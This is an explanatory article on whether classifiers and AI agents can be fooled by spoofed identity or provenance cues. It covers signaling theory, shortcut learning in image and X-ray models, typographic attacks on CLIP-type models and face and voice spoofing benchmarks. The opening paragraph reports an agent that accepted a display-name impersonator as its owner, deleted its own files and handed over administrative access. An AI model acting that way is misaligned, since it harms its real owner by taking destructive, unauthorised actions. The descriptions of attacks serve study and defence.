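# Can learned classifiers and AI agents be fooled by spoofed identity or provenance cues?

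## Cues, credentials and what spoofing does to them

In a test reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to that of an AI agent's owner, then wrote to the agent in a new private channel. The agent accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to delete its own files and hand over administrative access.

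A cue is an observable sign that usually goes with a certain identity or origin, such as a display name, logo, face, accent or writing style. People and many computer systems rely on cues because they are quick to read and mostly right. Spoofing means deliberately producing a cue, claim or mark to pass for someone or something else. The harm depends largely on how easily an outsider can copy the sign and on what the system does after accepting it.

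### The systems and the signs they rely on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from labelled examples. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and any feature that improves the match can end up in the rule. Some of these features are shortcuts, which predict the right answer in the training data but aren't what the task is about.

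A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and developers then usually train it to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, files, a browser or a command line. Its owner is the person whose instructions it should follow. Someone may still catch the wrong label a fooled classifier produces, but a fooled agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email.

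Signs of identity differ in how much they prove. An identity claim is a sender's unproven statement about who they are, such as a message that opens with "this is the IT department". A credential is a sign that an outsider cannot produce without a secret or an object. Digital signatures are the standard example. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Yesterday's signature fails the check if it is copied onto today's message, because the signature depends on the message. Logins often use a related method, the challenge-response protocol, in which the verifier sends a fresh random value, the user's device combines it with a secret, and the verifier checks the answer. An eavesdropper who recorded the last answer cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different.

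(Terminology varies here. NIST's *Glossary*, from the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has "authenticator" for the thing that a user possesses and controls, and keeps "credential" for the record that ties an identity to it. The broader everyday sense of "credential" covers both.)

Provenance is where a piece of content came from, who made it and what has happened to it since. Evidence of provenance can be a cue, such as a news agency's logo in the corner of a photograph, or a credential, such as a signature that the camera computed from the image data.

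Checking who someone is can involve recognition, authentication and authorisation. Recognition establishes that something looks like X. Authentication establishes that X sent it, ideally through something only X could have produced. Authorisation establishes that X may have the requested thing done. A system can get one right and the next wrong. For example, a bank may correctly authenticate a customer but then wrongly let them take money from somebody else's account. Shapira and colleagues write that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." In the Discord case, the agent had at most recognised its owner, but it went straight on to actions that also required authentication and authorisation.

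Biometrics, such as face and voice matching, are hard to classify in this scheme. NIST defines them as automated recognition of individuals, yet many systems use them to authenticate. A live face is hard to copy but easy to photograph, so it is a credential only to the extent that the system can distinguish a live face from a picture.

Credentials can also fail, either because attackers steal keys or because issuers make mistakes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) covers "agent spoofing", in which an attacker poses as a trusted agent to other agents. Attackers usually exploit weak authentication, but the survey also describes a flaw in email verification that let attackers obtain valid certificates for major web domains. A certificate is a signed statement of which key belongs to whom, so an attacker with a wrongly issued one passes every check that relies on it.

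### What a cue is worth, in numbers

Probability theory gives an exact measure of how much a cue should change anyone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue | genuine) / P(cue | impostor)

The prior odds are the odds that a request is genuine before anyone looks at the cue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the cue appears with the genuine source than with an impostor. A ratio of 1 means the cue carries no information.

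Suppose 80% of the requests reaching a system are genuine, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. The cue appears on 99% of genuine requests and 1% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 99. The posterior odds are then 396 to 1, so a request that carries the cue has a 99.75% probability of being genuine.

Suppose impostors learn to copy the cue, so that it appears on 90% of false requests. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.1 and the posterior odds to 4.4 to 1. The true probability that a request with the cue is genuine is then 81.5%, barely above the 80% estimate before checking the cue. A system trained on the earlier traffic still reports 99.75%, because it uses the old ratio and nothing in the request shows that the ratio has changed. Easy success may also attract more impostors. If they send half of all requests, the prior odds fall to 1 to 1 and the true probability to 52%, while the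 system still reports 99.75%.

The same example in counts, for every 1,000 requests:

| Situation | Genuine requests with the cue | False requests with the cue | Chance that a request with the cue is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors rarely show the cue | 792 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 99.75% |
| 90% of impostors show it | 792 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 81.5% |
| 90% show it, and impostors send half of all requests | 495 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 52% |

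Adding a second cue helps less than it seems to, because an impostor who copies one cue will usually copy the other. In the Discord case, the same person produced both the display name and the conversational tone that pointed to the owner. If two cues each have a ratio of 99 and impostors show them independently of each other, the combined ratio is 9,801. But if 90% of impostors show both cues, the combined ratio is about 1.1 again.

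### Error rates, and why ordinary accuracy misleads

False acceptance means letting an impostor through, and false rejection means turning away a genuine person or item. In the example above, a system that accepts every request with the cue starts with both rates at 1%. When impostors copy the cue, false acceptance rises to 90% but false rejection stays the same, so genuine users notice nothing. Many systems compute a score and accept whatever lies above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections, but it does not help against a perfect copy, which gets the same score as the original.

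Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, weights the two rates by the mix of cases in the test data. In the first situation it is 99%. If the operator keeps testing on stored requests from that period, measured accuracy stays at 99%, while accuracy on live traffic falls to about 81% in the second situation and 55% in the third. The impostors in the stored requests made no effort to show the cue, so those requests can't measure resistance to spoofing. Only a test with deliberately spoofed inputs can. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. It applies only to the attacks the testers tried, and a better attack may succeed more often.

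Accidental error and deliberate spoofing can look identical in a single case, such as a face matched to the wrong person, but they behave differently over time. A smudged lens or a bad phone line causes errors at a roughly constant rate, and those errors are no more likely where they would do the most damage. An impostor looks for an input that fools the system, reuses it, and targets accounts with money in them. Even with a 1% false acceptance rate, someone with a hundred independent tries has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

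### When a cue stays informative

Some copyable signs nevertheless keep their value for a long time. Economists' explanation for this goes back to *Job Market Signaling*, in which Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn anything about applicants' productivity from their education when applicants choose it themselves and know that employers are looking at it. He answered that the signal must cost less for more productive applicants. If it costs everyone the same, everyone responds to the wage offer in the same way, and the employer learns nothing.

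Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, in money and effort. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A low-productivity worker who acquires y* ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than the wage of 1 without it if y* is above 1. A high-productivity worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief about education keeps proving correct. Education does not raise productivity in this example, and it works as a signal only because acquiring y* costs a low-productivity worker more than the extra wage of 1.

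Now suppose a new service lets the first group acquire education at a cost of y/2 as well. With the bar at 1.5, a low-productivity worker nets 1.25 with the education and 1 without it, so everybody acquires it. Moving the bar doesn't restore the signal, because both groups would clear any bar below 2 and neither would try to clear a higher one. A display name has this problem from the start, because an impostor can type it as easily as its owner can. A digital signature is at the other extreme, because the key holder can produce it with almost no effort and practically no one else can produce it.

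The spread of language models has since tested this argument on a large scale. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, measuring how closely each was tailored to the job posting and how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because more tailored applications tended to take more effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models were widely adopted, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the platform's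 own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated hiring without the signal and found that employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They fitted their model to data from before language models, so both figures are projections. The cue in this case concerned applicants' ability, not their identity, and it lost its value because it became much easier for everyone to produce.

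Easier imitation can leave stronger applicants worse off even when their work still sets them apart. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that when AI makes imitation easier for weaker applicants, stronger applicants may have to produce more impressive work to stand apart, and the extra effort can outweigh what the tools save them. The model also includes evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial, where stronger applicants keep more of their effort advantage.

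### Classifiers whose subjects respond to them

In machine learning, a version of this problem is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops the usual assumption that future cases will resemble the training data. It describes a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and another, Contestant, sees it and may then alter his features at a cost. Jury tries to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features. In the paper's example, a school learns that the number of books in a household predicts success in class, and parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

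In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if the change costs less than 2. For a broad class of cost functions, Jury has a simple remedy. She scores people by the cost of acquiring their features and sets the threshold 2 units above the level she really cares about. People who start above that level can reach the threshold at a cost of less than 2, and those who start below it cannot. As in Vaccari's model, deserving people bear part of the cost, because they now have to change their features too. For cost functions in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a close approximation to the best classifier is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

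They tested the method on 7,076 user tips from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. A spammer can easily change a message's length, but removing the link defeats the purpose of sending it, so they modeled links as hard to give up and words as easy to add. The resulting classifier beat a standard one when there was even a small amount of gaming, including when those assumptions were somewhat wrong. However, the gaming was simulated rather than done by spammers responding to the new rule. The paper also gives good reason to doubt that keeping the rule secret would work instead, since outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions.

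"Gaming" in this literature covers conduct that is "not dishonest or against the rules", like buying the books. Spoofing is dishonest, so an institution can also defend itself by checking for it and punishing it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such audits to the model. In its example, a loan applicant can overstate assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught −1, a difference of 2. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies. At 40% detection it is 1.0, and the applicant earns the qualification. The applicant switches at 20% detection, where both options cost 0.6. In this model, checking more than that is wasteful, and also harmful because audits sometimes accuse honest people.

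Impersonation is harder to deter. The loan applicant has an honest way to get what he wants, but an impostor has no honest way to become the owner of an account, so faking only has to be more profitable than giving up. An impostor using a throwaway account also loses little when caught. By the same arithmetic, with no honest alternative and no penalty beyond failure, the detection rate needed to make the attempt unprofitable rises from 20% to 80%. Occasional audits are unlikely to reach that level, so the system has to check every request that matters before acting on it.

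## Image classifiers that learn a source mark instead of the object

An image classifier can come to rely on a mark of origin without anyone trying to deceive it. Suppose a developer collects photographs of horses and of other things, and many of the horse photographs come from photographers who print a copyright notice in the corner. In a simple classifier that outputs a probability, each training picture changes each of the internal numbers, called weights, by an amount proportional to

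(correct label − predicted probability) × strength of the feature

where the label is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else, and the difference in brackets is the error. A printed notice looks much the same every time, so each picture that carries it pushes the same few weights in the same direction. Horses differ in pose, colour and distance, so their pictures spread the push over many weights. The notice therefore gets a large weight early on. Once the classifier gives pictures with the notice a probability of 0.99, the error on them has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and they push the weights fifty times less than they did at the start. From then on, those pictures contribute very little to learning what a horse looks like.

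Developers normally check a classifier on pictures they kept out of training. If these come from the same collection, they carry the notice just as often, and the shortcut produces right answers there too. The flaw shows only when a picture has the notice or the horse but not both, for example in a horse photograph without a notice.

Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expression, and he could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

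### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in each part of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection. They were almost equally good at recognising horses. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 out of 100 and the neural network 81.60 in average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.

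The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each score was based on. This method works backwards from the classifier's output, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score and can be drawn in colour as a heat map. The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. The benchmark's makers had collected the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark.

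Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures to test whether the tag caused the classification. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests used individual pictures, so they show how the tag can mislead the classifier but not how often it would.

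The tag was one of several shortcuts. The researchers grouped the heat maps of all the horse pictures and found that the classifier also relied on the hurdles at riding competitions. It identified boats by the water under them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". The deep network had learned to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Only the automated grouping of heat maps revealed this shortcut, which was not found by eye.

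### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A medical image classifier can rely on a mark of the image's origin instead of signs of disease. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

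The 0.931 was misleading even as a measure of how well the model performed at the hospitals it was trained on. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861, because 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. The model itself scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. One of its clues was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

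Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate, 5%, but different splits between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it performed elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap also appeared when the researchers gave the NIH data the higher pneumonia rate. The problem isn't universal, though, since performance fell significantly at outside hospitals in only three of the study's five original comparisons.

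Many early COVID-19 models had an even easier shortcut. Their developers took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, gathered largely from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect over 99% of the time.

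DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at a new hospital, the usual safeguard, can miss shortcuts. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If either correlates with the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a model that relies on it will pass the test.

Medical researchers have since begun to screen data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. The networks showed that sharpness and contrast could predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, but detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.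 According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning was a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable X-ray models.

### Written labels that override the picture

Nobody in these hospitals was trying to fool the model, but an attacker would swap the markers deliberately. An attacker exploiting the horse classifier would first have to discover the tag, and could then only make the classifier answer "horse". Spoofing is much easier against models trained on pictures and text together.

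CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images paired with captions. One network converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers), another converts a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of possible labels and CLIP picks

the label t with the highest cos(f(image), g(t))

where f and g are the two networks and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Being able to read helps in training, because words that appear in a picture often appear in its caption too. But it also means that a word written on a piece of paper can pull the image's vector towards that word, whatever else the picture shows.

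*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting failures typographic attacks. In the researchers' examples, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. The researchers traced this to units in the network that respond to a concept in any form. One responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper". The note is an unverified label for the object, and the attacker can write any word on it.

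The largest set of real photographs for measuring the effect comes from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, who placed handwritten sticky notes next to everyday objects and took 1,162 pictures. They made a second version of each picture with the writing covered up. The models had to choose between the object and the written word, for example between "clock" and "taxi". Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the note lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested larger models that connect an image network to a language model and answer questions in words. The table shows one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, followed by some of these larger ones:

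| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the first two models followed the note more often than the object. A bigger language model generally helped, although Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. For the CLIP-type models, size made no visible difference, but training data did. With the writing visible, one design scored 88.7% after training on a large web collection and 71.2% after training on a subset chosen with OpenAI's CLIP. The subset kept the images that CLIP matched most closely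 to their captions, so this selection appears to have passed CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

Westerhoff and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 come from August 2024 and May 2025 versions, so they don't measure the leading models of late 2026. However, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still sways the CLIP networks that many large vision-language models use to process images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the attack on household robots, which may pick up the wrong object as a result. It also describes earlier work that traced the problem to particular attention heads in CLIP's later layers (components that move information between parts of the image).

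This suggests a repair inside the network. In the concept-localization study, intervening directly on the components responsible, without retraining, substantially improved both object recognition and question answering under attack. Models still have to read some text, such as road signs and medicine labels, so *QuISE* (2026) proposes editing only text that is irrelevant to the user's question. Text in an image can also contain an instruction, and the outcome then depends on how the language model distinguishes its user's words from other people's.

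### Detectors that learned the file format

Detectors of AI-generated images are meant to recognise the faint traces that an image generator leaves in its output. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that many had partly learned to recognise compression and image size instead. In most of the collections used to train such detectors, the real photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space and leave slight distortions, while the generated images are PNG files, which lose nothing. The generated images also come in a few fixed sizes, unlike the photographs, so a detector can score well by relying on these differences.

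The researchers examined GenImage, a collection of real photographs and images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated images even lightly, detectors trained on GenImage began to accept them as real. To check whether compression was just destroying the generators' traces, they also tested real portraits that had never been compressed. One detector recognised 80.4% of these as real, rising to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs contain no generator traces, so the detector must have been treating compression itself as a sign of authenticity. An impostor could easily exploit this by compressing a generated image, and many social media platforms already compress uploaded images.

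Grommelt and colleagues then corrected the training data by compressing the generated images to match the photographs, keeping only photographs of similar size, and balancing the subjects. This cut the training set from 320,000 images to about 75,000, yet average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Some individual results got worse. Detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from another generator, Wukong, which suggests that the earlier score partly reflected the image size the two generators share.

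The correction didn't make the detectors robust to compression. In a separate experiment that matched only compression, average accuracy on heavily compressed images rose from 50.6% to 55.1%, still close to guessing. Other differences remained in the data. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs from the one that supplied GenImage's real images, so a detector may learn the style of a collection.

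Later researchers have tried to keep detectors from learning such differences. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) generates variants of real photographs, so that real and fake images show the same content. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) instead models only what real images look like, and compares results on compressed and uncompressed photographs to check that the detector isn't relying on the file format.

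### Removing the mark

Correcting the training data helps when developers know what is wrong with it. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on data with equal pneumonia rates did best in Indiana. Changing the training method can also help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output did not depend on the direction of the X-ray beam. This model did better at outside hospitals.

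Deleting one visible mark is much less reliable. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cutting out the metal tokens would not have hidden it. Using more varied data does not guarantee a solution either. DeGrave and colleagues built a second COVID-19 collection with positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but the model trained on it also performed well on X-rays from its own source and poorly on those from other sources.

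A model corrected for one shortcut may also come to rely more on another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier findings that shortcuts "come in multiples where mitigating one amplifies others". *Inference Dynamics* (2026) suggests that the effect is real but not inevitable. It tested a correction on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. Correcting for one of these cues noticeably increased the influence of the other in 11.8% of cases, usually by a limited amount. Correcting for each cue in turn reduced the problem. However, both cues were known in advance, and nobody has a full list of such cues for most real image collections.

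*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why such a list matters. One remedy is to train the model to give the same answer for edited copies of a picture, with a different background or without the watermark. If the edits cover every shortcut, the model is left with the object itself, but in practice they never do. A training program also can't work out the missing shortcuts from the pictures and labels alone. If every horse photograph in a collection had a tag, and no other photograph did, "contains a horse" and "contains a tag" would fit the labels equally well, so someone would have to specify that the label refers to the animal.

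Heat maps can provide some of that information, but *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) notes that they can explain only shortcuts located at a particular place in the image. Compression and contrast affect the whole image, so heat maps can't explain shortcuts based on them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that a network's early layers mostly pick up the false cue and its later layers mostly lose the true one. It also found that the right place to intervene depends on the network and the data, so there may be no standard repair inside the network.

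Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected mark by changing or removing the mark in the test pictures. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) planted a short coloured line in the corner of 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. It then used one test set with the colours matched to the classes as in training, one with the colours swapped, and one without lines. A model that relies on the line does worse on the swapped set, while a model that ignores it scores the same on all three. The swapped set comes closest to a spoofing attack, because every picture in it carries the mark of the wrong class.

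## Face and voice recognition systems under impersonation

A face or voice recognition system has to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, even for people who were not in its training data. It does this by measuring how similar the recordings are, so it cannot by itself distinguish a person from a good copy of that person.

### How the system reaches a decision

When a user enrols, a neural network called an encoder converts a photograph or a few seconds of speech into a vector, and the system stores the vector. Developers train the encoder on recordings of many people, so that vectors from the same person point in nearly the same direction and vectors from different people don't. At each login the encoder converts a new recording, and the system accepts the user if

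cos(new vector, stored vector) ≥ threshold

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose account owners usually score between 0.6 and 0.9 and strangers score around 0. A threshold of 0.5 then lets in nearly every owner and almost no strangers. The threshold has to be well below 1 because people age, wear glasses, catch colds and log in from dark rooms.

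A system's false acceptance rate is usually measured on zero-effort impostors, random strangers who present their own face or voice. A rate of 1 in 10,000 means that two people's vectors are rarely close together. It doesn't measure how often the system accepts a copy of the owner's face or voice. If the system accepts the owner 98% of the time, it will also accept a perfect copy about 98% of the time, because the two get the same scores.

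Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested a standard speaker recognition system in *ASVspoof 5*, their paper on the database for the fifth ASVspoof challenge, part of a public series on fake speech. They reported the system's equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal. The EER was 5.22% against strangers speaking in their own voices and 32.11% against imitations of the right speaker. Of the 16 kinds of attack, 14 pushed it above 20%.

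The 32.11% figure understates the system's vulnerability, since it assumes a threshold so strict that the system also rejects 32.11% of genuine speakers. At the threshold suited to strangers who aren't imitating anyone, the system rejects only 5.22% of genuine speakers but would accept at least 32.11% of the imitations. The most effective attack, with an EER of 49.80%, used an old technique that joins short pieces of the victim's recorded speech. Because the pieces are in the victim's own voice, they probably score well on a system that measures similarity.

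### What an impostor can present

In a presentation attack, the impostor puts something in front of the camera or microphone, such as a printed photograph, a screen playing a video, a mask, or a loudspeaker playing a recording. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds recorded or synthetic media into the software behind it. One of ASVspoof 5's two tasks simulates injection attacks on voice systems, with fake speech entering a telephone line directly.

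Attackers can use voice cloning for both routes. A text-to-speech program can read any sentence in the victim's voice, and a voice conversion program can make one person's speech sound like another's. Current tools need only a few seconds of the victim's speech and no specialist knowledge, according to the challenge's full evaluation (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026).

Morphing targets the stored picture instead of the login. Software blends photographs of two people into one face, and, as NIST explains, a recognition system may then match the result to both of them. If an applicant gets a morph into a passport, two people can travel on it. The geometry shows why this works. If the morph's vector lies exactly halfway between two people's vectors, and those two vectors have a cosine of c, then the morph's cosine with each person is

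√((1 + c) / 2)

For two strangers with c = 0, the morph scores 0.71 against each of them, well above the example threshold of 0.5, although the two people would score 0 against each other. Accomplices who look somewhat alike, with c = 0.3, would each score 0.81 against their morph. Real morphs don't land exactly halfway between the two faces, but they cause the same problem. A threshold high enough to stop them would also reject many of the owner's own photographs.

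### Checking for a copy

Since a stricter threshold doesn't help, developers add a separate check for signs of copying. For faces, they call it liveness detection or presentation attack detection. A passive check examines the ordinary camera image for signs such as the flatness of paper, the pixel pattern of a screen or the edge of a mask. In an active check, the user has to do something, such as turn their head. This is similar to the challenge-response protocol used in logins, but weaker, because the correct response doesn't depend on a secret. Software that can animate the victim's face in real time can also make the face turn when required.

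Injected media contains no paper, screen or mask to detect, so the system has to find traces left by the generator or establish that the images came from a real camera. Synthetic-speech detectors look for generator traces in sound, some using the raw waveform and others a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. These detectors learn from labelled examples of genuine and fake speech, so they can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. Wang and colleagues note in their database paper that some earlier ASVspoof collections contained such shortcuts. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 therefore reduced the differences between genuine and fake recordings in volume, length, and silence at the beginning and end.

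A spoof check has two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations it classifies as attacks. These are the false acceptance and false rejection rates of the spoof check alone.

### Synthetic speech: ASVspoof 5

Earlier ASVspoof challenges mostly used studio recordings of about 100 people. The fifth used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 volunteers using their own equipment. The main test set had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fake ones, made by 16 methods that did not appear in the training data. The builders of some attacks could test them on stand-in detectors and adjust them. Seven of the 16 methods were adversarial, meaning that a filter altered the fake speech to fool the detector, the speaker recognition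 system or both.

Fifty-three teams took part. In the closed condition they could train detectors only on the challenge's own data, and in the open condition they could also use networks pretrained on large amounts of other speech. In their first summary of the results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) reported a best EER of 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. The two baseline detectors, built on designs that had done well in earlier challenges, had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%.

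These figures assume the best possible threshold, which the organisers could find only because they knew the answers. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. To measure how much this matters, the organisers also calculated

cost = 1.90 × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The weight of 1.90 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as refusing a genuine speaker, since (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.90. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The winning detector in the open condition had a cost of 0.075 at its best threshold, but 1.0 at the threshold set in advance, where it accepted every fake.

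This happened because the preset threshold of −0.64 was meant for log-likelihood ratios, but the detector's scores ran from 0 to 1, so all of them were above it. A detector that ranks fake and genuine speech well can therefore still make bad decisions. A simple conversion largely fixes the problem. The third-place detector already produced suitable scores, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

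Compression also made detection harder, especially with Encodec, a neural network that compresses sound. In the closed condition, the best detector's cost was 0.24 overall but 0.35 on Encodec recordings, and the second-best detector's cost reached 0.55. The leading detectors in the open condition stayed below 0.2. Even without any attack, compression raised the standard speaker recognition system's EER against strangers from 2.20% to 6.00%.

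Adversarial filters can badly weaken a detector, but they may also make fake speech less effective against speaker recognition. One filter raised a baseline detector's EER on a particular kind of synthetic speech from 16.44% to 50.02%, which is no better than guessing, but it also lowered the speaker recognition EER from 44.64% to 34.28%. An impostor who faces both checks must pass both with a single recording, so the leading teams in the challenge's second task combined them. On an error measure that counts strangers as well as fakes, the organisers' speaker recognition system scored 0.69 on its own. The best combined system scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one.

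*SASV 2022* (2022), the report on a contest for combined systems held two years before ASVspoof 5, gave a best EER of 0.13% and expressed the hope that this would calm concerns about spoofing. ASVspoof 5 reused that contest's baseline system, which scored 0.681 on the new recordings, hardly better than the 0.687 for speaker recognition with no working detector. The 2022 winner was not part of this comparison, but the baseline's failure suggests that results on the older recordings are a poor guide to performance with newer attacks and ordinary microphones.

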